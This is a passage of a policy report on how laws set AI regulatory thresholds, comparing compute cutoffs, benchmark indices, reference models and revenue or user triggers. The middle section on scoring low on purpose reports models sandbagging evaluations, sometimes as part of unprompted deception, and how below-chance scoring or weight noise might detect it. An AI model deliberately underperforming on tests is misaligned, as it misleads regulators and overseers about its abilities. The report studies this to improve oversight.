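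For the models of the time, the estimates were 30% to 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they ranged from 40% to 65%. The experts disagreed widely. Only seven answered every question, so the numbers are rough. The researchers also had to discard the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. If specialists with a briefing and a moderated discussion can misread such a question, a legislator with a one-page summary probably can too.

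Time horizons may mislead readers too. Fithian found that tasks don't get steadily harder as they get longer, and doubts that human time is the best unit for telling the public about AI progress.

Experiments on labels for AI products suggest that understanding a warning may not change behavior. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) studied labels modeled on the EU's energy labels, and participants thought the labels would help experts and non-experts communicate. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A label disclosing the flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less (d = −0.18 for moral trust) but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

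### An experiment on AI thresholds

A randomized experiment could compare the main kinds of threshold. Researchers would make up 20 AI models and decide in advance which five are dangerous, because nobody knows which real models are dangerous. Each participant would see the 20 models described in one of five ways: training compute, a pass rate, an index with a reference model, a time horizon, or a separate risk level for each dangerous ability. Half of the participants would also see error margins.

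The first questions would test comprehension, for example by asking whether the law covers a certain model and whether its score is too close to the threshold to be sure. Participants would then choose five models for a safety inspection. Someone who chose at random would find 1.25 of the dangerous models on average. The list should include difficult cases, such as a small model with strong reasoning and a model that specializes in hacking but has a low average score. The descriptions should be as accurate as the real measures, or the experiment would reward formats that are easy to read only because they leave out errors.

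To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) between two formats, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people.

Five formats would need almost 2,000 people, or about 3,300 if the researchers compared every pair and corrected for making ten comparisons. This is feasible with the public but not with legislators. The US has about 7,400 state legislators, and only 52 would take part if they responded at the 0.7% rate of the survey of local officials. A study that split those 52 between two formats could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 or more, which is larger than the effect of a vague sentence about uncertainty on trust in a figure. Legislative staff and agency officials would be more practical to recruit, and they would also do much of the reading if a threshold became law.

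## How do legal certainty and gaming affect the choice?

Developers and courts need different things from a threshold than voters do. A developer has to predict whether the law will apply to its next model, and a judge may have to decide whether officials applied the law correctly. Legal scholars have long studied how precise a rule should be for these purposes.

### Three qualities that conflict

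Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, says a good rule should be transparent, accessible and congruent. A transparent rule uses words with a definite meaning that everyone concerned accepts. An accessible rule is one people can apply to a real case without much effort. A congruent rule produces results that match its purpose. Transparency and accessibility are parts of legibility, and congruence is close to soundness.

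Diver's example is a rule for retiring airline pilots once the risk of keeping them outweighs the cost of replacing them. The table compares three versions of the rule and pairs each with the most similar AI threshold.

| Rule for pilots | Transparent | Accessible | Congruent | Similar AI threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flying after the 60th birthday | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Compute cutoff |
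| No flying if the pilot poses an "unreasonable risk" | No | Less than it seems | On paper | Red line |
| Tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | Yes | No | Perhaps well | Composite index |

The "unreasonable risk" rule is short, but applying it may require an official to examine as many facts as the tables list. Officials will also interpret it differently, which produces errors. A precise rule avoids those errors but introduces others, because its drafters can't foresee every case.

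Exceptions don't remove the conflict. If the law lets healthy 60-year-olds keep flying, someone has to define "healthy" and faces the same three choices again. The EU's compute presumption has this problem because it sets a clear number but leaves the grounds for an exemption unclear.

A clear number can also last a long time. The US adopted the age-60 rule in 1959, and Congress did not raise the age to 65 until 2007.

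Diver suggests measuring three qualities of a rule by asking people to apply it to invented cases. Congruence is how often their answers match what the drafter wanted, transparency is how often they agree with one another, and accessibility is how little time they need. An experiment on AI thresholds could record all three.

### When precision pays

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an official or judge gives a standard its content afterwards, case by case. A rule usually costs more to write and less to apply, so it pays when there are many cases. If R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s are the costs of deciding one case under each, the rule is cheaper when

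number of cases > (R − S) ÷ (s − r).

Suppose a precise test costs $2 million to develop and $20,000 per model to apply, while a vague standard costs $200,000 to write and $150,000 per model to apply. The test costs less in total once it covers 14 models. Epoch AI's median forecast implies about 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP during 2026. The test would save money if it lasted a year, but not if officials had to redevelop it at full cost every six months, because each version would cover only about ten models.

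This seems to favor vague standards for frontier AI, where there are few models and the technology changes quickly. For safety duties, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends starting mostly with broad principles under close oversight, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators know less than developers. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

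The argument is weaker for the trigger than for the duties. A vague duty creates uncertainty only for developers the law covers, but a vague trigger also affects developers the law was never meant to reach, because they have to check whether they are exempt. The number of cases in Kaplow's comparison should therefore include everyone who has to check. A small company can tell in minutes that it falls below a 10^26 cutoff, but it might need a lawyer to rule out that its model poses a "significant" danger.

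Kaplow also distinguishes a law's complexity from when its content is decided. The EU index has four decimal weights, but if officials fix them in advance, a developer can calculate its model's result before release. "Meaningful help" is much simpler to read, but the developer may not learn what it means until someone judges its model.

### What a court needs from a number

A dispute over teacher ratings in Houston shows what can happen when a score looks accurate but is secret. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the school district rated teachers from 2011 to 2015, partly with a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in students' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error. The school board treated teachers who scored −2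 or below as ineffective and aimed to retain no more than 15% of them.

The cutoff allowed for chance by dividing by the standard error. But SAS kept its software and formulas secret, even from the district, which never checked the scores. An expert working for the teachers had far more access than any teacher would, and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

Under earlier court decisions, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to be able to show any error. The court therefore refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. In *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, Ravitch (2017) quotes the court's observation that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The case then settled. According to AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers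 over scores they can't independently test or challenge.

The court treated the accuracy of the calculation as a separate question from whether the scores measured good teaching. It rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure to be constitutional, because a government only has to show that a measure is rationally connected to its goal. A compute cutoff is a rough measure, but anyone can recalculate it from the developer's records, so it would probably pass both tests. A more accurate index could fail the test of calculation accuracy if its formula were secret.

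The comparison is limited because many of the teachers had contracts that gave them a constitutional right to a fair hearing before dismissal, and a developer that only has to publish a report loses much less than a dismissed teacher. An order to keep a model off the market would be closer to the Houston case. EU law also requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, and its courts expect rules to be clear and predictable.

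A developer therefore needs advance notice of the threshold, a result others can reproduce, and reasons a court can review. Officials who revise an index every six months can meet the last two needs if they publish its tests, settings and weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator also supply the software to run the tests. If an index's operator keeps refitting it, as Epoch AI does, the regulator would need a frozen copy for each decision.

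Giving developers advance notice is harder, because a developer may start planning a year before training and the index could change twice or more before release. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the threshold to rise as models improve, which would usually help a developer whose model is below it. But they also expect officials to replace tests, and the new tests could bring a model that the earlier version of the index exempted under the law. The law would have to specify which version applies to a model already in training.

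A secret test meets all three needs less well, because a developer can't see what it will be tested on, repeat the test or find a flawed question. Public questions, however, can leak into training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let officials keep some questions hidden to check for models trained on the public ones.

Officials could also keep questions secret until after the test and then publish them, as some examination boards do. The law article *The Transparency Tax* (2018) argues that openness has drawbacks beyond some point, and it includes delayed disclosure among the ways to balance them. Publishing the questions afterward would let a developer challenge its result, but officials would need new questions for the next model.

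### Why distrusted agencies choose numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that agencies adopt strict calculation mainly when outsiders don't trust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit methods more uniform as railroads, power companies and rival agencies attacked its dam projects. Victorian actuaries, whose expertise the public respected more, told Parliament that judging an insurance company took discretion and couldn't be reduced to a formula.

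A new AI regulator is more like the Corps. It has no record to point to, and it faces rich companies that know more about their models than it does. Its officials can defend "your training run passed 10^26" more easily than "we think your model is dangerous". The same distrust helps explain why California's legislators wouldn't let the Attorney General adjust SB 53's definitions.

Porter argues that a number can protect an agency without being very accurate, because its main advantage is limiting personal discretion. But this protection also gives officials less reason to look further at a dangerous model that falls below the cutoff, since they can say that they followed the law.

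### Stopping just below the line

With a clear threshold, companies also know how to avoid the law. Many French labor rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements for a works council and profit-sharing. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that the number of firms drops sharply at that size and that an unusual number cluster just below it. The paper estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP if wages adjusted only partly, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely.

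Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) attribute part of the cluster to firms that reported fewer employees than they had. AI developers could similarly underreport compute, because the European Commission accepts estimates with errors of up to 30%. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.9 × 10^25, which is 25% too low, and fall below the EU's threshold.

Nobody could yet measure a cluster of AI models just below a compute threshold, because most public estimates of training compute are too rough to distinguish a run just below the threshold from one just above it.

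Developers may have a stronger incentive to stay below a compute cutoff than firms have to stay below 50 employees. Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional contrasts compute with the size thresholds in US banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so staying below a size threshold means giving up growth. Developers have to pay for compute, so they already have a reason to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another. A developer that reduces a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26 gives up about 9% of its compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, it can make up the difference in about a month.

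What a threshold measures determines whether stopping just below it is a problem. If a developer stops improving a model because it is close to helping novices make a weapon, the law has worked. But if the developer stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under a 10^26 cutoff and uses better methods instead, the model may be just as dangerous as one above the cutoff.

| Threshold | A cheap way to stay under it | What the developer loses | What could expose it |
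|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff | Use less compute, or kinds that don't count | Little, if better methods compensate | Records from the company that rents out the chips |
| Pass rate | Make the model fail a few more tasks | Perhaps some reputation | A second test by the regulator |
| Red line | Choose weak tests or read the wording narrowly | Nothing | An independent panel |
| Composite index | Lower one heavily weighted score | Perhaps some reputation | A second test, or scores that don't fit together |

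### Scoring low on purpose

Test-based thresholds give developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to seek low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to get a low score. A developer could make the model worse at the tests, either on all of them or on the one that lowers the index most. Or it could test an unchanged model badly, with poor prompts or tools.

Under their formula, a few more wrong answers might be enough to change a model's ranking. Qwen2.5-72B is only 0.12 above GPT-4o on the index, and about eight more wrong answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond, the science test, would put it below. On MMLU-Pro, which is much longer and has a lower weight per point, it would need more than 500.

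The proposal's money-saving screen would make evasion easier for stronger models. DeepSeek-V3 would have to lose about 32 points on MMLU-Pro to fall below GPT-4o on the full index. But the screen exempts any model that scores under 65% on that test, so DeepSeek-V3 could escape by losing just over 11 points. A regulator could keep most of the savings by running the remaining tests on a random sample of exempted models.

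Hobbhahn and colleagues propose banning developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical checks or whistleblowers to expose violations. They would also have the regulator specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got a much better score using the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's score would count instead.

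They also rely on reputation, since customers may take a low score as a sign that the model is poor. This should work reasonably well for mathematics and programming, but less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens and a low score may even reassure them. A developer could also show customers a high score achieved with its best tools and give the regulator a lower one from a basic setup. Exact instructions prevent this for question-and-answer tests, but Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that agents leave more room for it.

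#### When the model underperforms

A model can also perform below its ability without its developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that sandbagging can distort decisions about release and regulation, because most tests assume that the model is performing as well as it can. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which leading models did badly on selected tasks when told to, and some underperformed as part of a wider pattern of unprompted deception.

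The same work examines a method that psychologists use to detect patients who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about the same as a random guesser. A score far below that suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 198 questions with four options each, a random guesser gets about 50 right, and gets 38 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

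The method worked poorly on small language models. When told to underperform, they tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A model that always picks the first option will get about a quarter of the questions right if the answers are evenly spread, so its score looks like the result of guessing. Scores far below chance can also have causes other than deliberate underperformance, as DeepSeek-R1's did.

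A more basic limitation is that the method can miss a model that underperforms just enough to stay below a legal threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 60% can avoid a 50% line by scoring 45%, which is far from the level of guessing. To catch this, the regulator needs other evidence of what the model can do. Researchers have recovered some hidden ability by adding random noise to a model's weights, but outside testers often can't access the weights. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that needs only a series of scores, though it relies on a highly simplified mathematical model of an agent under test.

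These experiments show that models can hide ability, but not that any developer has used this to escape a law. No current AI law sets its threshold at a test score. However, the EU's rebuttal procedure already creates some incentive for low scores, because a developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can use them to argue that the model is less capable than the leading models.

### Open formulas and hidden ones

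Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to evade, and US bank regulators have tried this. In its yearly stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and sets capital requirements based partly on the results. One reason it kept parts of these models secret was to stop banks from tailoring their investments to them.

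Business groups sued in 2024, arguing that this secrecy violated the law on how US agencies make rules (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). In September 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half (Bao, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report). Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient.

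Disclosing the models also gave banks more to lobby about. In February 2026, their trade groups asked the Fed to divide loans into finer categories and give credit for hedges (investments that offset other risks), among other detailed changes, according to the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*. Some of these changes might make the models more accurate. But banks have little reason to point out errors that keep their own requirements low, and few outsiders know the models well enough to find them.

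An AI index would invite the same kind of lobbying. Removing the mathematics test from the EU index would exempt Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, so Google and Alibaba would have a reason to argue that competition mathematics has little to do with danger. They might be right, but a legislator would struggle to tell a good technical argument from a convenient one. With a compute cutoff, companies can still lobby over which compute counts, but most of the argument is about one number. When David Sacks objected to 10^25, anyone could see what change he wanted and whether it would raise or lower the cutoff.

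Secrecy would hide this influence without removing it, because companies could still lobby officials in private. If several developers stop just below a published cutoff, officials and journalists can see the pattern and ask the legislature to change it. If an unpublished formula covers four models and exempts a fifth, outsiders can't tell whether the fifth is less capable, its developer manipulated the test, or someone persuaded the regulator to change a weight.

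## Which designs give a regulator both accuracy and simplicity?

A regulator can pair a simple measure with a more accurate one, as Basel III does with its two capital ratios. The table lists five ways to do this for AI models.

| Design | Simple part | More accurate part |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise screening | A score on one cheap test | A full index for models that pass |
| Rebuttable presumption | A compute cutoff | Evidence about the particular model |
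| Reference model | The name of a known model | The tests that compare other models with it |
| Several triggers | Separate lines, such as revenue or number of users | Tests of ability and behavior |
| Public line with an annex | A sentence in the law | Tests and settings that an agency updates |

The designs differ in which errors the more accurate part can correct.

### Stepwise screening

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running the tests in their index in three steps to save money. Models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) are exempt. The others take GPQA-diamond (science) and MATH-level-5 (mathematics), with cutoffs of 40% and 45%. Models that pass take the remaining tests and get a full index. The percentages are illustrative, but they can be applied to the study's 33 models.

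| Step | Models tested | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 14 |
| GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 | 14 | 11 or 13 |
| Full index, with GPT-4o as the line | 11 or 13 | 9 |

The second step has two possible results because the proposal doesn't make clear whether a model is exempt if it fails one test or only if it fails both. Llama 3.1 405B fails only the science test and Claude 3 Opus fails only the mathematics test, so both are exempt under the first reading but not the second. None of the nine models that equal or beat GPT-4o are exempted under either reading.

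The proposal has six tests, including two agent tests that are probably the most expensive to run. Giving all six to all 33 models would mean 198 test runs, and the steps reduce this to 94 or 100. Only 11 or 13 models would take the agent tests.

The lenient reading, under which a model must fail both tests to be exempt, is safer. GPT-4o, the reference model, has a science score only 3.9 points above the cutoff. With new questions of the same difficulty and one run per test, the strict reading would exempt GPT-4o about one time in six. The lenient reading would exempt it about one time in 250, but it would require fully testing two more models. Averaging three runs, as the proposal recommends, would reduce the risk under the strict reading to about one in 13 if the questions' difficulty varies evenly.

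False negatives in the early steps matter more than false positives, because a later step can still clear a harmless model that was flagged, but nobody retests a dangerous model that was exempted. If each of three steps flags 95% of dangerous models and the errors are independent, the whole screen catches only 0.95³, or about 86%, of them.

An early exemption can hide a testing mistake, as DeepSeek-R1's faulty run shows. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, which is believable for a weak model. The clearest sign of the fault was its score on GPQA-diamond, far below what guessing would produce, but the stepwise procedure would have exempted R1 before it took that test.

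A compute cutoff would be a much worse first step for these models. By the earlier count, five of the nine models that matched GPT-4o fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator that tested only models above it would have missed those five.

Vanschoren describes a similar screen, but some models would undergo safety tests whatever their general ability. These are models intended for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, and models that show warning signs of manipulation or loss of control. Retesting a random sample of exempt models would catch some others. But a model that is good only at hacking could score too low on the general screen to be sent to safety tests, and the other checks could miss it too.

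### A presumption that evidence can overturn

The EU's compute threshold is a rebuttable presumption, so a developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The developer pays for the evidence, and the Commission only has to assess it. This is reasonable because the developer knows its model best, but it also means that a developer may not bother to contest the presumption.

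If preparing a case for an exemption costs €300,000 and the exemption would save €2 million, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 15%. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers little reason to expect success. It describes exemptions as exceptional and requires the Commission to reject arguments that aren't "sufficiently substantiated". If developers rarely seek exemptions, the presumption works like a fixed cutoff.

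The notification deadline makes rebuttal harder. The developer presents its arguments with its notification, which is due within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing resources in advance. A developer may therefore have to make its case before it has a finished model to test.

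When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, Article 52 also lets a developer with new reasons ask for a reassessment after six months. It provides no such procedure for a model covered by the compute presumption, even though that model is just as likely to fall behind the leaders.

No developer seems to have publicly reported using the EU's rebuttal procedure, but this is weak evidence about how well it works, because a developer could make its case confidentially and enforcement is recent. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

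A clear standard of proof would make the procedure more useful. The law could exempt any model that scores below the reference model on a published index. Under this rule, all three false positives in the earlier count of 33 models could get exemptions, because they scored below GPT-4o.

The five false negatives would remain, because no developer below the threshold has a reason to argue that its model should be covered. Only the Commission can correct those errors, by designating the models itself. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports on an internal document showing that the Commission had given the designation criteria a lower priority.

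### A line named after a model

"At least as capable as GPT-4o" is easier to understand than an index value of 0.99. Legislators may have used GPT-4o, and they can compare its answers with those of newer models. But they can't tell from the name alone how many models the law would cover. The table shows what would happen to the 33 models under four choices of reference model.

| Reference model | Index | Models covered |
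|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 |

A reference model also goes out of date quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example for February 2025, but wrote that by July OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They would raise the threshold as models improve, so that it always separates the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the best of the rest. But to set the threshold this way, someone must already have decided which models are the most advanced, which the threshold was supposed to determine.

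*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI to include systems no more than a year behind the best. A regulator could turn this into a rule that covers any model scoring at least as high as the best model of a year earlier, without having to choose a model by hand. A developer would then know the threshold a year before release, which isn't possible when the threshold depends on a competitor's next model. But like a relative compute threshold, this one would keep rising, so a model with a given dangerous ability would eventually fall below it.

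The regulator also has to be able to repeat the comparison over time. A company may offer several versions of a model under one name, so the law should name a dated version. When officials replace a test, they need the reference model's score on the new one, and they can't get it if the company has withdrawn the model. A reference model with downloadable weights would avoid this problem, because the regulator could keep a copy and retest it for as long as necessary. DeepSeek-V3, which ranks fifth in the EU study, is one such model.

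### Several triggers side by side

A law with two triggers can cover models that meet either one or only models that meet both. Suppose each trigger correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, their errors are independent, and 10 of 100 models are dangerous. In the last three columns, a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as 2, 10 or 50.

| Rule | Dangerous missed | Harmless flagged | Harm if a miss counts 2 | Harm if a miss counts 10 | Harm if a miss counts 50 |
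|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 1 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 59 |
| Either trigger | 0.1 | 17.1 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 22.1 |
| Both triggers | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 19.9 | 95.9 |

A rule that applies when either of two triggers is met suits cases where the duties are light and misses would be very harmful, while a rule that requires both triggers suits heavy duties. Adding a second trigger changes less if the two tend to be wrong in the same cases.

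#### Ability and behavior

Vanschoren would combine tests of general ability with safety tests, which check what a model does when someone asks for dangerous help or tries to misuse it. A moderately capable model that readily assists with a cyberattack could do more harm than a stronger model that refuses. The proposal bases classification on a "combination" of the two kinds of test, which suggests that both must flag a model. But Vanschoren also writes that safety tests can identify risky models that aren't among the most capable, which suggests that either kind is enough.

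Safety tests aren't ready for laws to rely on them heavily. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests. Many cover only a narrow problem, and many include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Yet the proposed screen would use these early-stage tests in its first step, where a mistake is hardest to correct.

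The threshold would also be hard to set, because a strict one could cover many ordinary models. On AI Luminate, a public safety test that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models gave unacceptable answers more than 10% of the time. A developer could also train a model to refuse the questions on a known test without removing the underlying ability. AI Luminate keeps some of its questions private to make this harder, but a model that refuses in a test may still be dangerous if someone steals it and removes its safeguards.

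#### Number of users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a model's reach, which it defines as the number of people who interact with the model directly. Its main concern is bias. A chatbot that slants its answers about an election has little effect on society with a thousand users, but it could have a large effect with 50 million, even if it is far from the most capable model.

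Each company that offers a model would report how many users sent the model more than a set number of requests that month. Chatbot users are fairly easy to count, but people who reach a model through another company's software are harder to count. Suppose a developer has 400,000 chatbot users and 100 business customers, one of which runs an app with 3 million users. The developer would count each business customer as one user, for a total of 400,100, so the app's operator would have to report its 3 million separately.

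The proposal has two thresholds. A company with thousands of users or more would have to report, which Röttger and colleagues expect to include hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count as a source of systemic risk only if the model had millions of users in total. Nobody yet knows how many people use each model, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either number.

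They reject two simpler measures of reach. Downloads and social media mentions show whether a model is popular, but not how many people use it. Surveys fail because many people know they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them.

A user count is easy to understand but a poor trigger for rules about catastrophic risk. Röttger and colleagues say that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model used only by its developer's staff has almost no reach, however dangerous it is. The proposal also leaves out people who run a downloaded model privately, because they would add little to the total, but one of them could easily be a criminal.

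The duties would also need to fit the risk that triggers them. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, doesn't reduce political bias. Röttger and colleagues think most of the EU's duties are general enough to cover both kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that a trigger based on reach could draw attention away from the most capable models and require officials with different expertise. A separate trigger with duties about bias would avoid some of these problems.

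#### Revenue and research spending

Company-based thresholds are also easy to understand, and an auditor can check them. California's SB 53 imposes most of its duties only on developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue condition to protect smaller startups.

Lawfare defends the revenue threshold as a way to place responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. Revenue is a weaker guide to which companies those are than this defense implies, because it measures past sales. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as a large developer until January 2028. It could release several models before then under the lighter rules.

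Research spending is a better early sign than revenue, because a company has to pay for chips and researchers before it has a model to sell. The FRONTIER Act uses both measures for its higher tiers but joins them with "and", so a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Joining them with "or" would close that gap. It would also cover companies that earn a lot from other products and train only one large model.

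Adding a revenue condition to a compute threshold can only reduce the number of companies with heavy duties, so it can't help with models that fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek's latest model at the time of the Carnegie Endowment article fell below California's threshold. US government testing had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and to tricks that bypass safeguards.

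Whatever trigger it chooses, a law can also regulate companies rather than individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for this because risk also depends on a company's security, hardware and management, and because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. In the count of 33 models, the EU's compute threshold covered four of the nine capable ones. If a company with one model above the threshold had to apply the duties to all its models, the law would cover seven of the nine, missing only DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. It would also cover weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, and should require less of developers for those.

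### A public line with a technical annex

A legislature could put a one-sentence standard in the law, such as "at least as capable as the reference model", and let an agency keep the tests and settings in an annex. The public part would stay short, and officials could replace a leaked test without a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that governments be able to change the measure as well as its value. The table compares three ways to do this.

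| | EU delegated acts | SB 53's review | Proposal for the EU index |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | When the Commission decides | Every year from 2027 | Every six months |
| What can change | Compute figure, benchmarks, criteria for designation | The law's definitions | Tests, thresholds, test instructions |
| Who decides | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | State legislature | The regulator, perhaps with an expert group |

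In the EU, the Commission can change the compute figure and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules the law empowers it to adopt. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend this to six. If every change to the index needed a delegated act, the objection period could take up the whole six-month cycle. A faster cycle would require the delegated act to set only the main principles and leave the tests to guidance.

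California's procedure gives the most control to elected politicians. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but according to the National Law Review, the department can only recommend changes. New laws in California usually take effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 might not become law until January 2028. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by two-thirds in that year.

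*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. If California changed its definitions, both states would have to pass their own amendments to keep the thresholds aligned, which would add a further delay.

An agency that can update a threshold quickly may not do so. By August 2026 the Commission hadn't used its power to change the compute figure. Officials may have other priorities, and any change will annoy someone. A legislature could require the agency to publish a decision by a fixed date on whether to change the threshold. Alternatively, it could let the threshold expire unless the agency renews it. An expiry date is riskier, because companies that want no threshold would only have to delay the renewal.

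#### When the annex keeps growing

The main objection to an annex is that officials keep adding to it until nobody can follow the rule. The Basel rules on bank capital grew this way as regulators tried to capture real differences between assets, and an AI annex could grow the same way.

Suppose the EU adopted the full index, the stepwise screen, safety tests and the measure of reach. The index has six tests, so it would need six weights, a constant and a reference score. The screen would add three cutoffs, and safety tests for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice would add at least four more. Reach would need a minimum number of requests, a time period and two thresholds. Officials would have to set at least 19 numbers, which they might revise twice a year, and the prompts would still need to be specified.

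A limit on the annex's size would help. The law could allow only six tests, so officials would have to remove one to add another. Replacing the weighted formula with a plain average would remove seven of the 19 numbers, and this change didn't alter any decisions for the 33 models and four tests in the EU study. Vanschoren recommends an expert group that would remove old tests as well as add new ones, but doesn't propose a limit.

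Editing even a short annex can change what the law means. Removing the mathematics test, for example, would exempt two of the nine covered models without changing the public sentence about GPT-4o. Legislators who don't understand the formula might never notice. So before each update takes effect, the agency should publish a list of the models that would gain or lose duties, with a reason for each.

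The EU already requires part of this. Under Article 52, the European Commission must keep an up-to-date public list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The article doesn't require a list of exempt models or an explanation of changes. A journalist could see that a model had disappeared from the list, but would have to ask the Commission whether the model, the test or the threshold had changed.
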